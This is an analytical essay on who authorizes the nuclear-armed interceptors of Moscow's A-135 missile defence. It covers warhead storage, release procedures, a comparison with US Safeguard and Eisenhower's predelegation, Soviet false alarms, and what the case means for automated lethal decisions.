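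Sutyagin (2012) writes in *Atomic Accounting*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London, that non-strategic warheads can leave storage only on the direct order of the General Staff. "Non-strategic" usually means nuclear weapons other than long-range missiles and bombers, and Sutyagin includes the interceptors' warheads. The 12th Main Directorate answers to the General Staff, not to the units that fire the weapons, and those units' crews never touch the warheads. The commander at Sofrino therefore could not arm the interceptors alone, even if the computers indicated an attack.

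Fitting the warheads would be a human authorization in the sense used earlier, given hours or days before any automatic firing. But the people who gave the order would have no radar track to look at. They would be judging from a political crisis that Moscow might soon need nuclear interceptors, without knowing how many warheads would come or whether the first to appear on a screen would be real.

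Fitting the warheads to the missiles leaves most of the earlier questions open. A person or a machine still has to switch the system to combat mode and enable fire, and it remains unknown whether an officer approves each shot. A false track that would have launched an unarmed missile before the warheads were fitted could now cause a nuclear explosion. The General Staff would also have to decide how many interceptors to arm and for how long. According to the note on storage, the Directorate can probably keep weapons outside their stores for days and perhaps weeks, and the original order reflects anyone's judgement of the current danger less and less over that time.

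Arming the interceptors might also alarm the other side. The Japan Times (2022) quoted Podvig as saying that satellites or other means would detect Russia moving tactical warheads out of storage. He was discussing weapons for use against Ukraine, but trucks leaving Borovsk-1 for sites around the capital would also be hard to hide. An opponent could take them as a sign that Moscow expected a nuclear exchange or planned to start one. Russian leaders might therefore delay the order to arm the interceptors in a crisis, which would leave them unarmed if a surprise attack came.

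### How well supported the report is

Podvig's 2017 paper cites only Stukalin's article for the claim about the interceptors. Podvig had written in 2012 that all the available evidence pointed to separate storage, but did not say what that evidence was.

Sutyagin supports the general rule, writing that Russia never fits non-strategic warheads to their missiles or aircraft in peacetime and that even its strategic bombers fly with dummies. He draws on his experience as an air-defence officer in the Soviet forces, so he is not merely repeating Podvig. But he thanks Podvig and Hans Kristensen, an American specialist in nuclear arsenals, for comments on his study, so the three may share some sources.

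Kristensen is also the lead author of the best-known public estimates. In *Russian nuclear forces*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Kristensen and Korda judged that all of Russia's roughly 1,558 non-strategic warheads were at central storage sites in January 2024. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) wrote that analysts think Russia keeps these warheads apart from their launchers. They also warned that reports on Russian weapons often cite one another, sometimes without the reader knowing, which makes claims look better supported than they are. That warning applies here because the evidence consists of one published report about the interceptors and a general rule accepted by a small circle of researchers.

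The store at Borovsk doesn't show whether most of the warheads are kept on missiles. Sutyagin mentions that warheads contain tritium boosters and neutron generators, which degrade and need replacing, so troops would want a store and a workshop near Moscow even if most of the warheads were on missiles.

### Whether Soviet practice was the same

Votintsev is a better source for the A-35 and A-35M, and he recalled that only mock-ups stood on the launchers. He was worried about keeping liquid-fuelled missiles in the open. The A-135's 53T6 burns solid fuel and sits in a closed silo, so his reason doesn't apply to that system.

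Sutyagin describes Soviet rules that would have allowed interceptors to carry their warheads. He writes that until 1991–92 the military deployed warheads to forces on permanent combat readiness, including missile defence, or stored them beside those forces. Crews could fit warheads to interceptors only if no unauthorized person could get at the system. That condition would have been hard to meet for A-35 missiles on open launchers but easy for missiles in closed silos inside a guarded site.

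The first A-135 interceptors, which were on trial duty by 1991, may therefore have carried warheads. If Sutyagin is right, that changed with the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–92, in which Washington and Moscow each promised to withdraw many shorter-range nuclear weapons. Moscow offered to move all its non-strategic warheads into storage. The A-135 did not go on combat duty until 1995, so its interceptors may never have carried warheads while on combat duty.

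This explanation holds only if Moscow counts interceptor warheads as non-strategic, as Sutyagin and Kristensen do, and it is unclear whether Moscow does. The interceptors have a short range, but they are meant to stop strategic missiles, and a separate treaty limited their number until 2002.

### What the warhead estimates assume

The 2025 estimate in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put Russia's usable stockpile at about 4,309 nuclear warheads, of which about 1,477 were non-strategic. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) raised these figures to about 4,400 and 1,794. Most of the increase came from a revision of the estimate after US Strategic Command published its figures, so it doesn't mean that Russia built 300 more non-strategic weapons in a year.

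The 2026 estimate describes the A-135 as equipped with 68 "nuclear-tipped" interceptors. The term probably refers to the type of weapon and not its daily condition, because the same article reports no indication that Russia fits warheads to non-strategic launchers under normal circumstances. The estimate allows 107 warheads for the A-135 and the coastal defence forces together, which would leave 39 for coastal defence if each interceptor has one. It expresses low confidence in these numbers.

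Sutyagin also arrives at 68 warheads. He explains that Russian planners assign warheads to a unit according to its tasks, and that the 12th Main Directorate has a standing order to issue that number when told to. An assigned warhead can therefore be in a store many kilometres from its missile. The figure comes from the number of interceptors that *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists at the five sites. Nobody outside Russia has counted the warheads, so the agreement between the estimates shows only that the analysts assumed one warhead per missile.

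In December 2024, President Vladimir Putin told the Defence Ministry's leadership that non-strategic nuclear forces should stay on constant alert. Kristensen and colleagues could not tell whether he meant only the launchers or the warheads as well. If he meant the warheads too, and the order covered Moscow's defences, the interceptors might now be armed all the time, which would remove the first human safeguard.

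### Low confidence and relaxed readiness

Podvig infers from the storage report that Russia's leaders must have rather low confidence in the defence, because it is much less effective without warheads on its missiles. The estimate in the 1985 Soviet memo that the A-135 would stop only one or two intercontinental missiles is separate evidence for this view.

The memo is a good source for official expectations. It comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who from 1974 to 1990 was a senior adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. Its figures were secret and meant for officials who had to plan around them, so there was no need to impress the public. But they were forecasts, because the A-135 had not yet gone through its main trials. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, shows from the same archive that a decision of July 1985 scheduled the system to be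 ready for tests in 1987.

The memo also doesn't confirm that Russia stores the warheads separately, because a military can have little confidence in its interceptors and still keep them armed. It does make the reported arrangement look odd, because a defence able to stop one or two missiles would be most useful against an accidental launch or a strike by a country with a small arsenal. An accidental launch would probably come without a threatening period, so unarmed interceptors couldn't stop one of the few attacks they might otherwise defeat. Leaders who relied on the system for that purpose would presumably keep at least a few interceptors armed, which favours Podvig's reading.

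A 1983 US National Intelligence Estimate, which Podvig quotes, judged that the Soviets probably lacked high confidence in their missile defences against a large, undamaged American attack, but would see considerable value in them against a "degraded" retaliatory attack, meaning one by the forces that had survived a Soviet first strike. Storing the warheads separately would be little disadvantage in such a war, because Moscow would choose when to strike and could arm its interceptors beforehand.

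Safety and the promises of 1991–92 could be enough to explain why the warheads were kept in storage. Low confidence in the system's performance probably made unarmed interceptors easier to accept, but it was not necessarily the reason for them.

### How Russia releases its strategic weapons

Much more is known about the release of Russia's long-range missiles, submarine missiles and bombers. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book, reconstructs the procedure from a few unclassified accounts, chiefly a 1995 book by the American analyst Bruce Blair. In response to an attack, the procedure would run roughly as follows.

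1. Satellites detect the launches and radars confirm them. The early-warning centre sends a "missile attack" signal to the General Staff and to the central command post for air defence, where duty officers assess whether it is credible.
2. The signal activates Kazbek, a communications system that connects the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Its portable terminals are the "nuclear briefcases".
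3. The president issues a preliminary command. This connects all the links of the command system so that a launch order can pass through it, but it does not launch anything.
4. The president decides whether to strike. The General Staff then sends the launch order, with codes that prove it is genuine and codes that release the weapons.

No one is supposed to be able to authorize nuclear release alone. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications), writes that permission takes effect only when codes arrive from at least two of the three terminals. Kristensen and colleagues report that the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff must co-sign the president's order.

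The system also blocks a launch order unless there has been a "missile attack" signal. For a first strike, when no enemy missiles are in the air, staff at the central command post would have to generate the signal by hand, on the orders of both the president and the defence minister.

Perimeter, the backup described earlier, allows a command centre to use its own launch codes if the centre has lost contact with the president, sensors have recorded nuclear explosions on Russian territory, and the president has given permission in advance. Under an earlier plan, the system, once activated, would have sent the launch order automatically unless somebody stopped it in time. Planners rejected this version because they feared that nobody might be able to stop it.

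### Whether the same codes govern the interceptors

None of these sources says that the codes and orders for strategic weapons also apply to Moscow's interceptors. The reference chapter covers missiles, submarines and bombers. Ryabikhin describes Kazbek as the command system of the strategic nuclear forces, meaning the same three. Kristensen and colleagues write that the president needs a co-signature before Russia can launch "any nuclear weapons", which, taken literally, would include the interceptors. But they were discussing the circumstances in which Putin might strike another country, and may not have had missile defence in mind.

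American intelligence agencies had good reason to find out who could fire the interceptors. But the CIA's 1983 inventory relied on satellite photographs, which show silos and radars but not who has authority to order a launch. The passage that Podvig quotes from the National Intelligence Estimate deals with the defence's performance rather than release authority.

The warning signal at least connects the two procedures, because it went to both the General Staff and the air defence command post. In Soviet times the missile defence troops belonged to the Air Defence Forces, and Ryabikhin says early warning and missile defence still exchange data closely. The signal that alerted the president could therefore have alerted the A-135 at the same time. This would fit Sputnik's remark that the system enters combat mode while the leadership is deciding on a counterstrike.

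According to the reference chapter, a large enough number of detections might send that signal to the top of the command system without confirmation by the duty officers. Ryabikhin writes that the designers automated the warning messages as far as they could. They first planned to let an operator watch the satellite picture as a check, but later removed that channel, arguing that experts had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be swayed by emotion. The operator can still report separately that a warning looks false. This seems to conflict with Suchkov's account that staff made the final decision on the North Korean launch, although a single missile in peacetime may be handled differently from a mass attack.

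A warning does not by itself authorize the firing of a nuclear weapon. If the interceptors needed a separate coded order from the president, that order would have to arrive within minutes, while the president was also deciding whether to retaliate.

The designers could have avoided this by attaching permission for the interceptors to the preliminary command, which comes before the decision to retaliate. Or the order to fit the warheads could have included permission to use them, leaving later decisions to the commander at Sofrino. That would have been predelegation, which the United States used for its own nuclear air defences. With Perimeter, Soviet planners accepted permission given in advance under stated conditions, but decided against one scheme in which a machine would have acted unless someone stopped it. They may have judged the risks of the interceptors differently, because an interceptor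 launched by mistake would explode over Russia, whereas a mistaken order to launch the strategic forces would start a nuclear war.

### Reports of a conventional charge

The custody question would largely disappear if the 53T6 no longer carried a nuclear charge, and according to several reports Russia has been working towards this. Sutyagin writes that a state contract of January 1991 ordered a study called Samolet-M, which was to make the interceptors accurate enough to work without nuclear charges, and that redesigned short-range missiles had been flight-tested since at least 1997. Air Recognition reports that the present missile carries a nuclear warhead of several kilotons, and that engineers were developing a fragmentation warhead for the upgraded version.

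The planned date for the change has slipped repeatedly. In 2012 Sutyagin wrote that a new, fully non-nuclear system was planned for about 2015. AIN's *Russia to Modernize Moscow Missile Defense* (2019) said that conventionally armed interceptors would be ready in 2022. Kristensen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the new system had been due by the end of 2025 and that there was no sign it had entered service. They think it may rely less on nuclear warheads.

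Sutyagin rejected the suggestion that the interceptors in the silos were already non-nuclear. He argued that their accuracy had not suddenly improved and that Russia, which had missed its deadlines on simpler weapons, was unlikely to have finished a non-nuclear interceptor early. Later events have supported his view of the schedule. Khomenko's *Inside Moscow's A-135 Missile Shield, a Soviet-Era System Armed With Nuclear Interceptors* relays a June 2026 analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, which found that the defence may still depend on nuclear charges of around 10 kilotons. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that the 53T6 is still nuclear-armed, though Russia could have converted some of the missiles without announcing it.

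Sutyagin says that the charges are designed to explode at heights of 5 to 30 km. The reference chapter on strategic forces gives a formula for the distance at which a blast destroys ordinary city buildings:

radius in km = 4 × (yield in megatons)^(1/3)

For 10 kilotons, or 0.01 megatons, this comes to about 0.9 km. An explosion at the planned height would therefore be too high to flatten buildings in Moscow, although it could still injure people's eyes, damage electronics and spread some radioactive material. A mistaken launch would be more dangerous if the missile failed and its warhead exploded near the ground.

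A conventional charge would remove most of this danger and the need for a separate store. Crews could leave loaded interceptors in their silos all year, and a false track could lead to a launch without an order from the General Staff. Any human control would then have to come from the people at Sofrino, in the minutes or seconds of the engagement.

### The evidence for each point

In the table, a step is "documented" if someone with direct knowledge has described it in print, "reported" if the claim comes from a secondary source, and "inferred" if it follows from other facts about the system.

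| Point | A-35 and A-35M | A-135 | Basis for the A-135 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mating the warhead | Documented: crews fitted warheads at the technical base | Reported: troops would fit warheads only in a threatening period | Podvig, citing Stukalin; the general storage rule fits |
| Ordering combat mode | Inferred: probably an officer, given the weak link to early warning | Unknown: an officer or an automatic signal | Accounts describe the change of mode but not who orders it |
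| Enabling fire | Unknown | Reported, if this is what Shakirov's button does | Student notes on Shakirov's paper |
| Approving each shot | Unknown | Reported, but the accounts conflict | Khodarenok against it; Poroskov and Sputnik in 2023 suggest operators choose |
| Aborting after launch | Unknown | Inferred: at most a few seconds, if a control exists | Radio contact is poor or absent until the engine stops |

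## American nuclear-armed defences as a documented comparison

The United States also built a missile defence with nuclear-armed interceptors, Safeguard, which became operational in North Dakota in 1975. Its engineers described how permission to fire reached the missiles. A computer could run a whole engagement, but only after people had released the weapons. President Dwight Eisenhower had given the military advance permission to use older weapons meant to shoot down bombers. These records don't show what Moscow did, but they document two ways another state combined automatic fire control with human control over nuclear weapons.

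### What Safeguard's computers did

Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, began studying missile defence for the US Army in 1955. According to *History of ABM Development*, the first part of Bell's own history of the project, its engineers reported that December that the short reaction times would require all operations to be automatic, "with only the power of veto exercised by man." They thought the 10 to 15 minutes of early warning could be used more flexibly. The engineers had reached much the same conclusion as Cheburin, who said sixty years later that people's brains were too slow, but they still wanted people to be able to stop the system.

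The first planned deployment, Sentinel, was to protect cities. Many people objected to nuclear interceptors near their homes, and in 1969 President Richard Nixon redirected the programme, renamed Safeguard, towards protecting missile silos. After the ABM Treaty, only one site remained, near Grand Forks. Brookings' *Spartan and Sprint antiballistic missiles* lists 30 Spartans and about 60 Sprints there in 1975. Spartan was to intercept warheads above the atmosphere, and the very fast Sprint was to intercept those that got through. The A-135's two interceptors had similar roles. The *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting* from March 1969, published in Foreign Relations of the United States, give yields of 4 megatons for Spartan and 2 kilotons for Sprint.

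*SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System* (Brown, Fabisch and Rifenberg, 1975) describes how Safeguard's computers divided the work. A long-range radar found the attacking missiles, picked out the threatening objects and sent their tracks to a missile direction centre. The computers there combined the tracks with data from a second radar, managed the battle and guided the interceptors. They had to send the radar new commands every few milliseconds.

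The 1969 minutes give the long-range radar's range as 1,500 to 2,000 miles, which a warhead at 7 km/s covers in about six to eight minutes. An early design for Spartan had a range of 300 nautical miles and a top speed of 2.7 km/s. To meet the warhead at full range, it would have to fly for more than three minutes, leaving one to three minutes for everything else, similar to the margin calculated for the A-35.

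According to *Chapter 4. SAFEGUARD System*, the designers automated tactical functions wherever this was feasible and cost-effective. "System release" was the only human action that was a "sequential link", meaning a step the process could not continue without. After release, the computers would choose targets, launch interceptors and detonate them even if the officers did nothing, so Safeguard did not require human authorization for each shot.

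### How permission reached the missiles

The release went through two sets of equipment, which *Chapter 12. Ballistic Missile Defense Center* and *Chapter 11. Data Processing System* describe in detail.

1. The president authorized the use of nuclear weapons. The authorization went to the Combat Operations Center inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, the headquarters of the general responsible for defending the continental United States against air attack.
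2. Staff there used two control units to send a coded message, the Nuclear Employment Authority. The same equipment could withdraw the authority.
3. Safeguard's own command centre, in the same mountain, forwarded the message to North Dakota. Equipment there decoded it and reported the new status to the crew's displays and to the computers that ran the battle.
4. A separate transmitter, which the history places at Safeguard's command centre, sent an "enable" message to every group of missiles. Receivers checked it for errors and passed it to a switch in each missile's underground cell.
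5. The switches closed the firing circuits, and the computers could launch.

In its safe position, the electromechanical switch in the cell interrupted the firing unit's charging and trigger circuits and one of the launch-order signals. If the software had classified a false track as a warhead before release, the open circuit would therefore have blocked its launch order. The A-135's software has a command called "Enabling Missile Preparation", but it is unclear whether any such physical barrier backs it up.

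The designers also kept the nuclear authority separate from ordinary data. Most of the command centre's software ran in regular cycles, checking for messages to process. The program that forwarded the authority started only when the coded message arrived through a separate hardware entry point. An officer could type in some other messages if the normal data link failed, but the separate entry point was presumably meant to prevent anyone from entering the authority by hand.

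Earlier Army systems had relied on the responsible officers being close to the weapon. Safeguard's missiles were hundreds of miles from Cheyenne Mountain, and release had to be faster than in any system the Nuclear Weapon System Safety Committee had reviewed. The history doesn't give the release time in seconds, but it shows that engineers treated human release as something they could speed up, like the radars and computers.

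The organization that designed the equipment wrote the history, so the history is excellent evidence about the equipment but weaker evidence about who would have decided to use it. It says that the commander acted "after receipt of presidential authority", which could mean an order during an attack or permission that the president had given earlier. Nixon and his advisers discussed costs, yields and the Chinese threat at the 1969 meeting, but the minutes record no discussion of releasing the weapons.

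### What the operators could still do

Once the authority had arrived, officers at the command centre could intervene in several ways. For an individual target, the commander could select "Hold Fire", "Cease Engage" or "Force Intercept". "Spartan Hold Fire" and "Nuclear Enable Inhibit" evidently applied more widely. A second officer, the tactical director, could change the defence mode and missile allocation, and controlled "the launch and burst of individual missiles".

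The last phrase suggests that an officer could have stopped a missile in flight from detonating, probably with "Cease Engage". The history doesn't explain how the command worked or how late it could take effect. A Sprint intercepted warheads in the last seconds before impact, so an officer would have had little chance to judge a single shot. It would have been more practical to stop all fire, or to stop a Spartan, which was slower.

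Some orders from higher command took effect automatically at the North Dakota site, while others appeared on a screen for an officer there to carry out. The history calls the first kind "controls" and the second "directives", but doesn't list which commands belonged to each. If "Hold Fire" was a directive, it would have been slower to take effect and easier to miss.

The name of another command, "Hostile Identification Enable", suggests that a person had to permit the computers to label objects as hostile. A monitor at the software test site recorded both this setting and the authority to use nuclear weapons, so "system release" may have required two permissions rather than one.

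That American monitor shows that a system could routinely record permission to fire. Moiseenko's Soviet memoir mentions no such signal at Aldan, and the American example makes that omission slightly more suggestive, though crews at a test range did not need a president's permission to fire.

Safeguard also had a hardware barrier against launches during exercises. One part of the computer could generate a simulated attack while the other responded as in battle, and a control unit between them interrupted every command path to the launchers. The A-35M's veterans describe no such barrier, though the system may have had one. The false alarm of November 1978 does not resolve the question, because Tyurin did not say whether the firing complexes reacted.

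The U.S. Army had very little time to see how any of this would work in practice with Safeguard. Its *SMDC History* describes an operations plan signed in October 1975, and the system left service in February 1976.

### Advance permission for weapons against bombers

Before missile defences existed, the United States deployed thousands of nuclear weapons to stop Soviet bombers. They included the Army's Nike Hercules, a ground-launched guided missile, and Genie, an unguided rocket carried by fighter aircraft. The historian Christopher Bright found that air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal in 1961, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

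The argument for predelegation came from a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In February 1955 they recommended nuclear warheads as the main armament of air defence and "advance authority" for their instant use. They wanted to attack bombers as far from their targets as possible, and thought the period after detection would be too short and hectic for commanders to obtain permission. They also argued that small charges exploding high in the air would do little harm to people below.

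On 18 April 1956, Eisenhower signed an authorization that allowed the military to use nuclear weapons for air defence in certain emergencies without asking again. The arrangement was supposed to be secret, but in September 1957 General Earle Partridge, head of the Continental Air Defense Command, explained it to a magazine. He said the president had approved the use of any available weapon "without reference to anybody" if a hostile aircraft was in the system. He added that officers would probably be on the phone to Washington when the weapon went off.

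In May 1957 Eisenhower approved guidelines that also covered other nuclear weapons, and in late 1959 he approved detailed instructions for commanders. According to the National Security Archive, these commanders included the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. The commanders could respond to certain attacks with nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president.

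A draft of the guidelines, as summarized in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, barred commanders from using nuclear weapons against minor attacks, limited them to the size and number necessary, and required them to report to the president immediately. In December 1958 Eisenhower also worried that senior commanders might pass this authority to subordinates, such as the head of a single army in Europe, without presidential approval.

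The rules remained looser for defence than for attack. McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, summarized the instructions then in force in a September 1964 memo, published by the National Security Archive. Senior commanders could act without consulting the president only against threatening military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers or submarines about to launch missiles. In other cases they had to make every effort to reach the president first, as far as the survival of their command allowed. Eisenhower had considered advance permission for such targets "a very much less serious matter", because the explosions would be far from civilians.

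Bundy's category would have covered Spartan and Sprint, since both were to explode in or above the atmosphere. But he wrote his memo ten years before Safeguard was ready, so it doesn't show that Safeguard's commander had advance permission to fire them.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American leaders narrowed a standing permission to use nuclear weapons in air defence. The rules for the Florida area allowed only conventional explosives. General John Gerhart, the commander of North American air defence, asked whether this overrode his authority to use nuclear weapons if Soviet bombers came from Cuba. He pointed out that in most places Nike Hercules units had no conventional warheads. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that defence around Florida was to remain non-nuclear unless a pattern of actions elsewhere indicated an attack.

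A senior officer then asked whether Gerhart was right about the warheads. The staff found that he mostly was, as 34 sites had two conventional warheads each. The unit bound for Florida had conventional warheads on all 72 of its missiles, so it could obey the restriction and still fight, but most other batteries would have been almost useless under the same order. The problem would be more severe for the A-135 as long as all its interceptors depend on nuclear charges, because refusing nuclear release would disable the whole defence.

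### The two countries on the five points

| Point | Safeguard | Defences against bombers | A-135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mating the warhead | Apparently done in peacetime, since missiles stood ready in their cells | Nuclear warheads were already at the Nike Hercules sites | Reportedly only in a threatening period |
| Ordering combat mode | Officers could set the defence mode | Not described in the released summaries | Unknown: an officer or an automatic signal |
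| Enabling fire | A coded release and an enable message | The president's permission in advance, with conditions | Reported, if this is what Shakirov's button does |
| Approving each shot | Not required, but officers could forbid or force an interception | Left to the military | Accounts conflict |
| Aborting after launch | Probably possible, since officers had control over the burst | Impossible for Genie, an unguided rocket | At most a few seconds, if a control exists |

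The United States and the Soviet Union both automated the last minutes of a missile interception because warheads arrived too quickly for people to do the calculations. American engineers still left the decision to use nuclear weapons to people. In Safeguard, a person had to authorize release separately, through dedicated codes and circuits. For Nike Hercules and Genie, the president had made the decision in advance and delegated part of it to commanders.

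Khodarenok's and Shakirov's conflicting accounts can be reconciled if Shakirov's button enables the A-135 once, for all later shots. Safeguard worked this way, and its engineers faced almost the same problem in the same decade.

The American record is still not evidence that Soviet engineers did the same. The two states had different systems of political control over nuclear weapons, and the table shows a large difference at the first step. The Americans kept nuclear warheads with their defensive missiles and relied on codes, switches and orders to prevent their use. Moscow reportedly relies on storing the warheads separately. A state that does this may see less need for a coded switch in every silo, or it may want both.

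### Whether Moscow would have kept tighter control

The Soviet system was probably more centralized. The Soviets kept warheads in separate custody, required codes from more than one leader and rejected a fully automatic Perimeter, which suggests that they were unwilling to rely on any single commander or machine. Their leaders would have had similar reasons to distrust a radar commander with dozens of nuclear interceptors beside the capital.

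Soviet leaders also had less need to delegate. Eisenhower's advance permission covered thousands of weapons spread across a continent, and a commander might have had to act against one group of bombers while communications elsewhere were failing. The A-135 has a single command post at Sofrino, close to the General Staff. Soviet leaders could have kept the decision to themselves and sent permission over a short, protected line, much as permission was to be sent from Cheyenne Mountain to North Dakota.

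But the short distance also meant that the people giving permission would be among the targets. With Pershing 2 or submarine-launched missiles on the way, they might have had only minutes to reach shelter, confirm the attack and decide whether to retaliate. If the interceptors had needed a separate order from them, the defence could have failed because they were too busy with these tasks to give it.

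Eisenhower's distinction between defensive and offensive use would also have applied in Moscow, since the interceptors would not strike another country. A leadership that refused to delegate the launch of intercontinental missiles could still have let an officer fire interceptors at incoming warheads. Votintsev's 1963 order to shoot down an intruding aircraft shows that Soviet air defence commanders already had some freedom with conventional weapons.

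The case for central control is strongest for mating warheads to interceptors, since there is at least some evidence of how Russia handles the warheads, while delegation is most plausible in the minutes after warning, when asking for permission would cause the most delay. If leaders kept the arming order for themselves and delegated the rest to Sofrino in advance, they would have had more control in peacetime than the Americans had over Nike Hercules, but possibly less during an attack than the president was meant to have over Safeguard. That arrangement fits the reports about storage and the time available, but no published Soviet order confirms it.

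## What the Moscow case implies for delegating lethal decisions

Moscow's missile defence is weak evidence that people can safely leave lethal decisions to machines. Soviet and Russian crews have operated nuclear interceptors since the early 1970s, but they have never fired one at an enemy warhead, and for most of that time the missiles at the launch sites probably carried no nuclear charges. The case is more useful for working out what "human control" could mean when an engagement is too fast for anyone to supervise. Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but it is unclear from the published wording whether those promises cover defensive interceptors.

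### Fifty years of service as a precedent

A supporter of autonomous weapons could point out that computers near Moscow have been able to run nuclear engagements for half a century without a disaster. The supporter could then argue that a drone that picks its own targets is no cause for alarm, since it carries only a few kilograms of explosive.

Other states never clearly accepted automatic firing. The ABM Treaty limited how many launchers and interceptors each superpower could have, but did not cover who or what would authorize a launch. Moscow kept its firing procedure secret, so foreign governments could not approve or reject it.

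The lack of accidents is also weak evidence that the system was safe. A false track could cause a nuclear explosion only while the interceptors carried their warheads, the system was in combat mode and someone or something had enabled it to fire. With its warheads in storage, the A-135 may never have been in that state. Even if Russia had secretly armed and enabled it in five crises without an accident, the chance of an accident could still be as high as 45 per cent per crisis, because at that rate there is a 5 per cent chance that five crises in a row would pass without one (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

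The computers near Moscow also have an unusually narrow task. They look for objects falling towards one city at several kilometres per second, and there are no bystanders at an altitude of 30 km. A drone that hunts soldiers has to distinguish them from civilians and from soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently are already used in a few conflict zones, though not widely, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Little of the A-135's record, whatever its worth, applies to these weapons.

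The precedent supports a narrower claim that against some targets only a machine can time the shot. A rule that a person must approve every launch would make the A-135 nearly useless against a large attack and cause similar problems for conventional missile defences. States that have such defences are unlikely to agree to such a rule.

### Past false alarms and an enabled system

We can learn more from near misses than from a record without incidents. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) records no case in which Moscow's interceptors reacted to a false alarm. Podvig warns that the record is fragmentary and comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, though he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. His study doesn't mention the false alarm of November 1978, when a simulator at the missile defence corps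 sent warning of an imaginary American attack up the chain of command, and there may have been others like it.

The table lists the main errors that Podvig describes. The last column is inferred from how the A-35M and A-135 worked and assumes the system was armed and enabled at the time.

| Date | What went wrong | How it ended | Likely response of an enabled system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | A technical fault sent the missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert | All but one of about thirty command centres recognized the mistake | None, since the order named no target |
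| January 1978 | A commander in the Far East ran training data that showed an attack from China | The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact | Search the sky and find nothing |
| March 1979 | Computers treated the path of an American missile, used for calibration, as real | Nobody activated the procedure for retaliation | Search the sky and find nothing |
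| September 1983 | Satellite software misread a signal in difficult light and reported several American launches | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false | Search the sky and find nothing |
| January 1995 | A radar on the Kola peninsula detected a Norwegian research rocket | The rocket flew north, as Norway had announced | Possibly track it, then ignore it if the predicted path was right |

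In three of these cases, an enabled defence would probably not have fired, because the interceptors need a continuous track from the ground radars that guide them, and neither training data nor sunlight produces a radar echo. In the January 1978 alarm, this check would have come late. If the imaginary missiles had been heading for Moscow at 7 km/s, they would have been about 2,900 km away when the army cancelled the alarm. That is roughly the range of the A-35's long-range radars, so the radars would only just have begun searching for them.

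The Norwegian rocket was a real object, so a second radar would have confirmed the detection instead of exposing a mistake. The rocket was launched some 1,850 km from Moscow and climbed to about 1,500 km, and the Don-2N may have been able to see it. Whether an enabled system fired would then have depended on whether its computers worked out that the rocket would not land on the city. The A-135 was still on trial duty that January. The news agency Interfax reported that the missile defence system had intercepted the rocket, but withdrew the story about an hour later. Podvig points out that Russia had no missile defence in that region.

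The most dangerous error for an automatic defence would start inside its own radars or computers. Examples include the November 1978 simulation and the false targets that the A-35M's radars regularly produced. If officers had enabled fire because of the 1983 satellite alarm, and a radar had then produced a false target, the two unrelated faults would have seemed to confirm each other.

People caught some of these errors by using knowledge that was not in the data. Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely, did not believe the Americans would start a war with only a few missiles, and knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. An officer deciding whether to enable fire might have several minutes to weigh such knowledge, but one approving a shot in 16 seconds would not. Petrov's doubt about small attacks would mislead a missile defence crew. Soviet officials expected the A-135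 to stop only one or two intercontinental missiles, so a crew that dismissed small attacks as implausible would ignore the only ones it had much chance of stopping.

Almost all the officers who received the mistaken order of the mid-1970s recognized that it was wrong. If the Moscow system switches to combat mode on an automatic signal, no officer is there to recognize a mistake at that step. But one division obeyed the order, so a person is not a perfect safeguard, and the Moscow defence has only one command post.

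Podvig argues that writers have somewhat exaggerated the danger of the 1983 alarm, because Soviet forces were not supposed to retaliate on a warning alone. At most, the leadership would have issued the preliminary command, which lets a later launch order pass through the system. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, usually the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

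A missile defence cannot wait for the explosions it is meant to prevent. The interceptors therefore lack what Podvig considers perhaps the most important safeguard for the strategic forces. He also says that the threshold for issuing the preliminary command was not prohibitively high, because the command did not launch anything. If it had also authorized firing the interceptors, a false alarm could have enabled the nuclear weapons around Moscow even if no intercontinental missiles were launched.

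### Whether defence is different from attack

Eisenhower thought advance permission for nuclear air defence was much less serious than permission to attack, because the explosions would be far from civilians. His reasoning seems to fit missile defence even better, because an interceptor's target is an unmanned object that is about to kill many people. If the computers mistakenly fire at a decoy, they only waste a missile.

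With a conventional charge this argument is strong, although debris can still fall on people. With a nuclear charge, an error also means an atomic explosion over the region the defence is meant to protect. The explosion could harm people below even at the planned height, and it would do much more harm if the missile failed and exploded low. It could also disturb the radars, an effect the Soviet high-altitude tests were meant to measure, just when the crew needed to know whether real warheads were coming.

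An explosion over Moscow could also mislead Russia's own commanders. In the Soviet procedure Podvig describes, nuclear explosions on the country's territory usually confirmed an attack. Suppose a false alarm led the leadership to issue the preliminary command and the crew at Sofrino to enable fire, and the computers then fired at a false target. The General Staff might mistake the interceptor's explosion for the confirmation it was waiting for. If the explosion also disrupted communications, a reserve command post might conclude that it had lost the leadership, which was another condition for launching a retaliatory strike without further orders.

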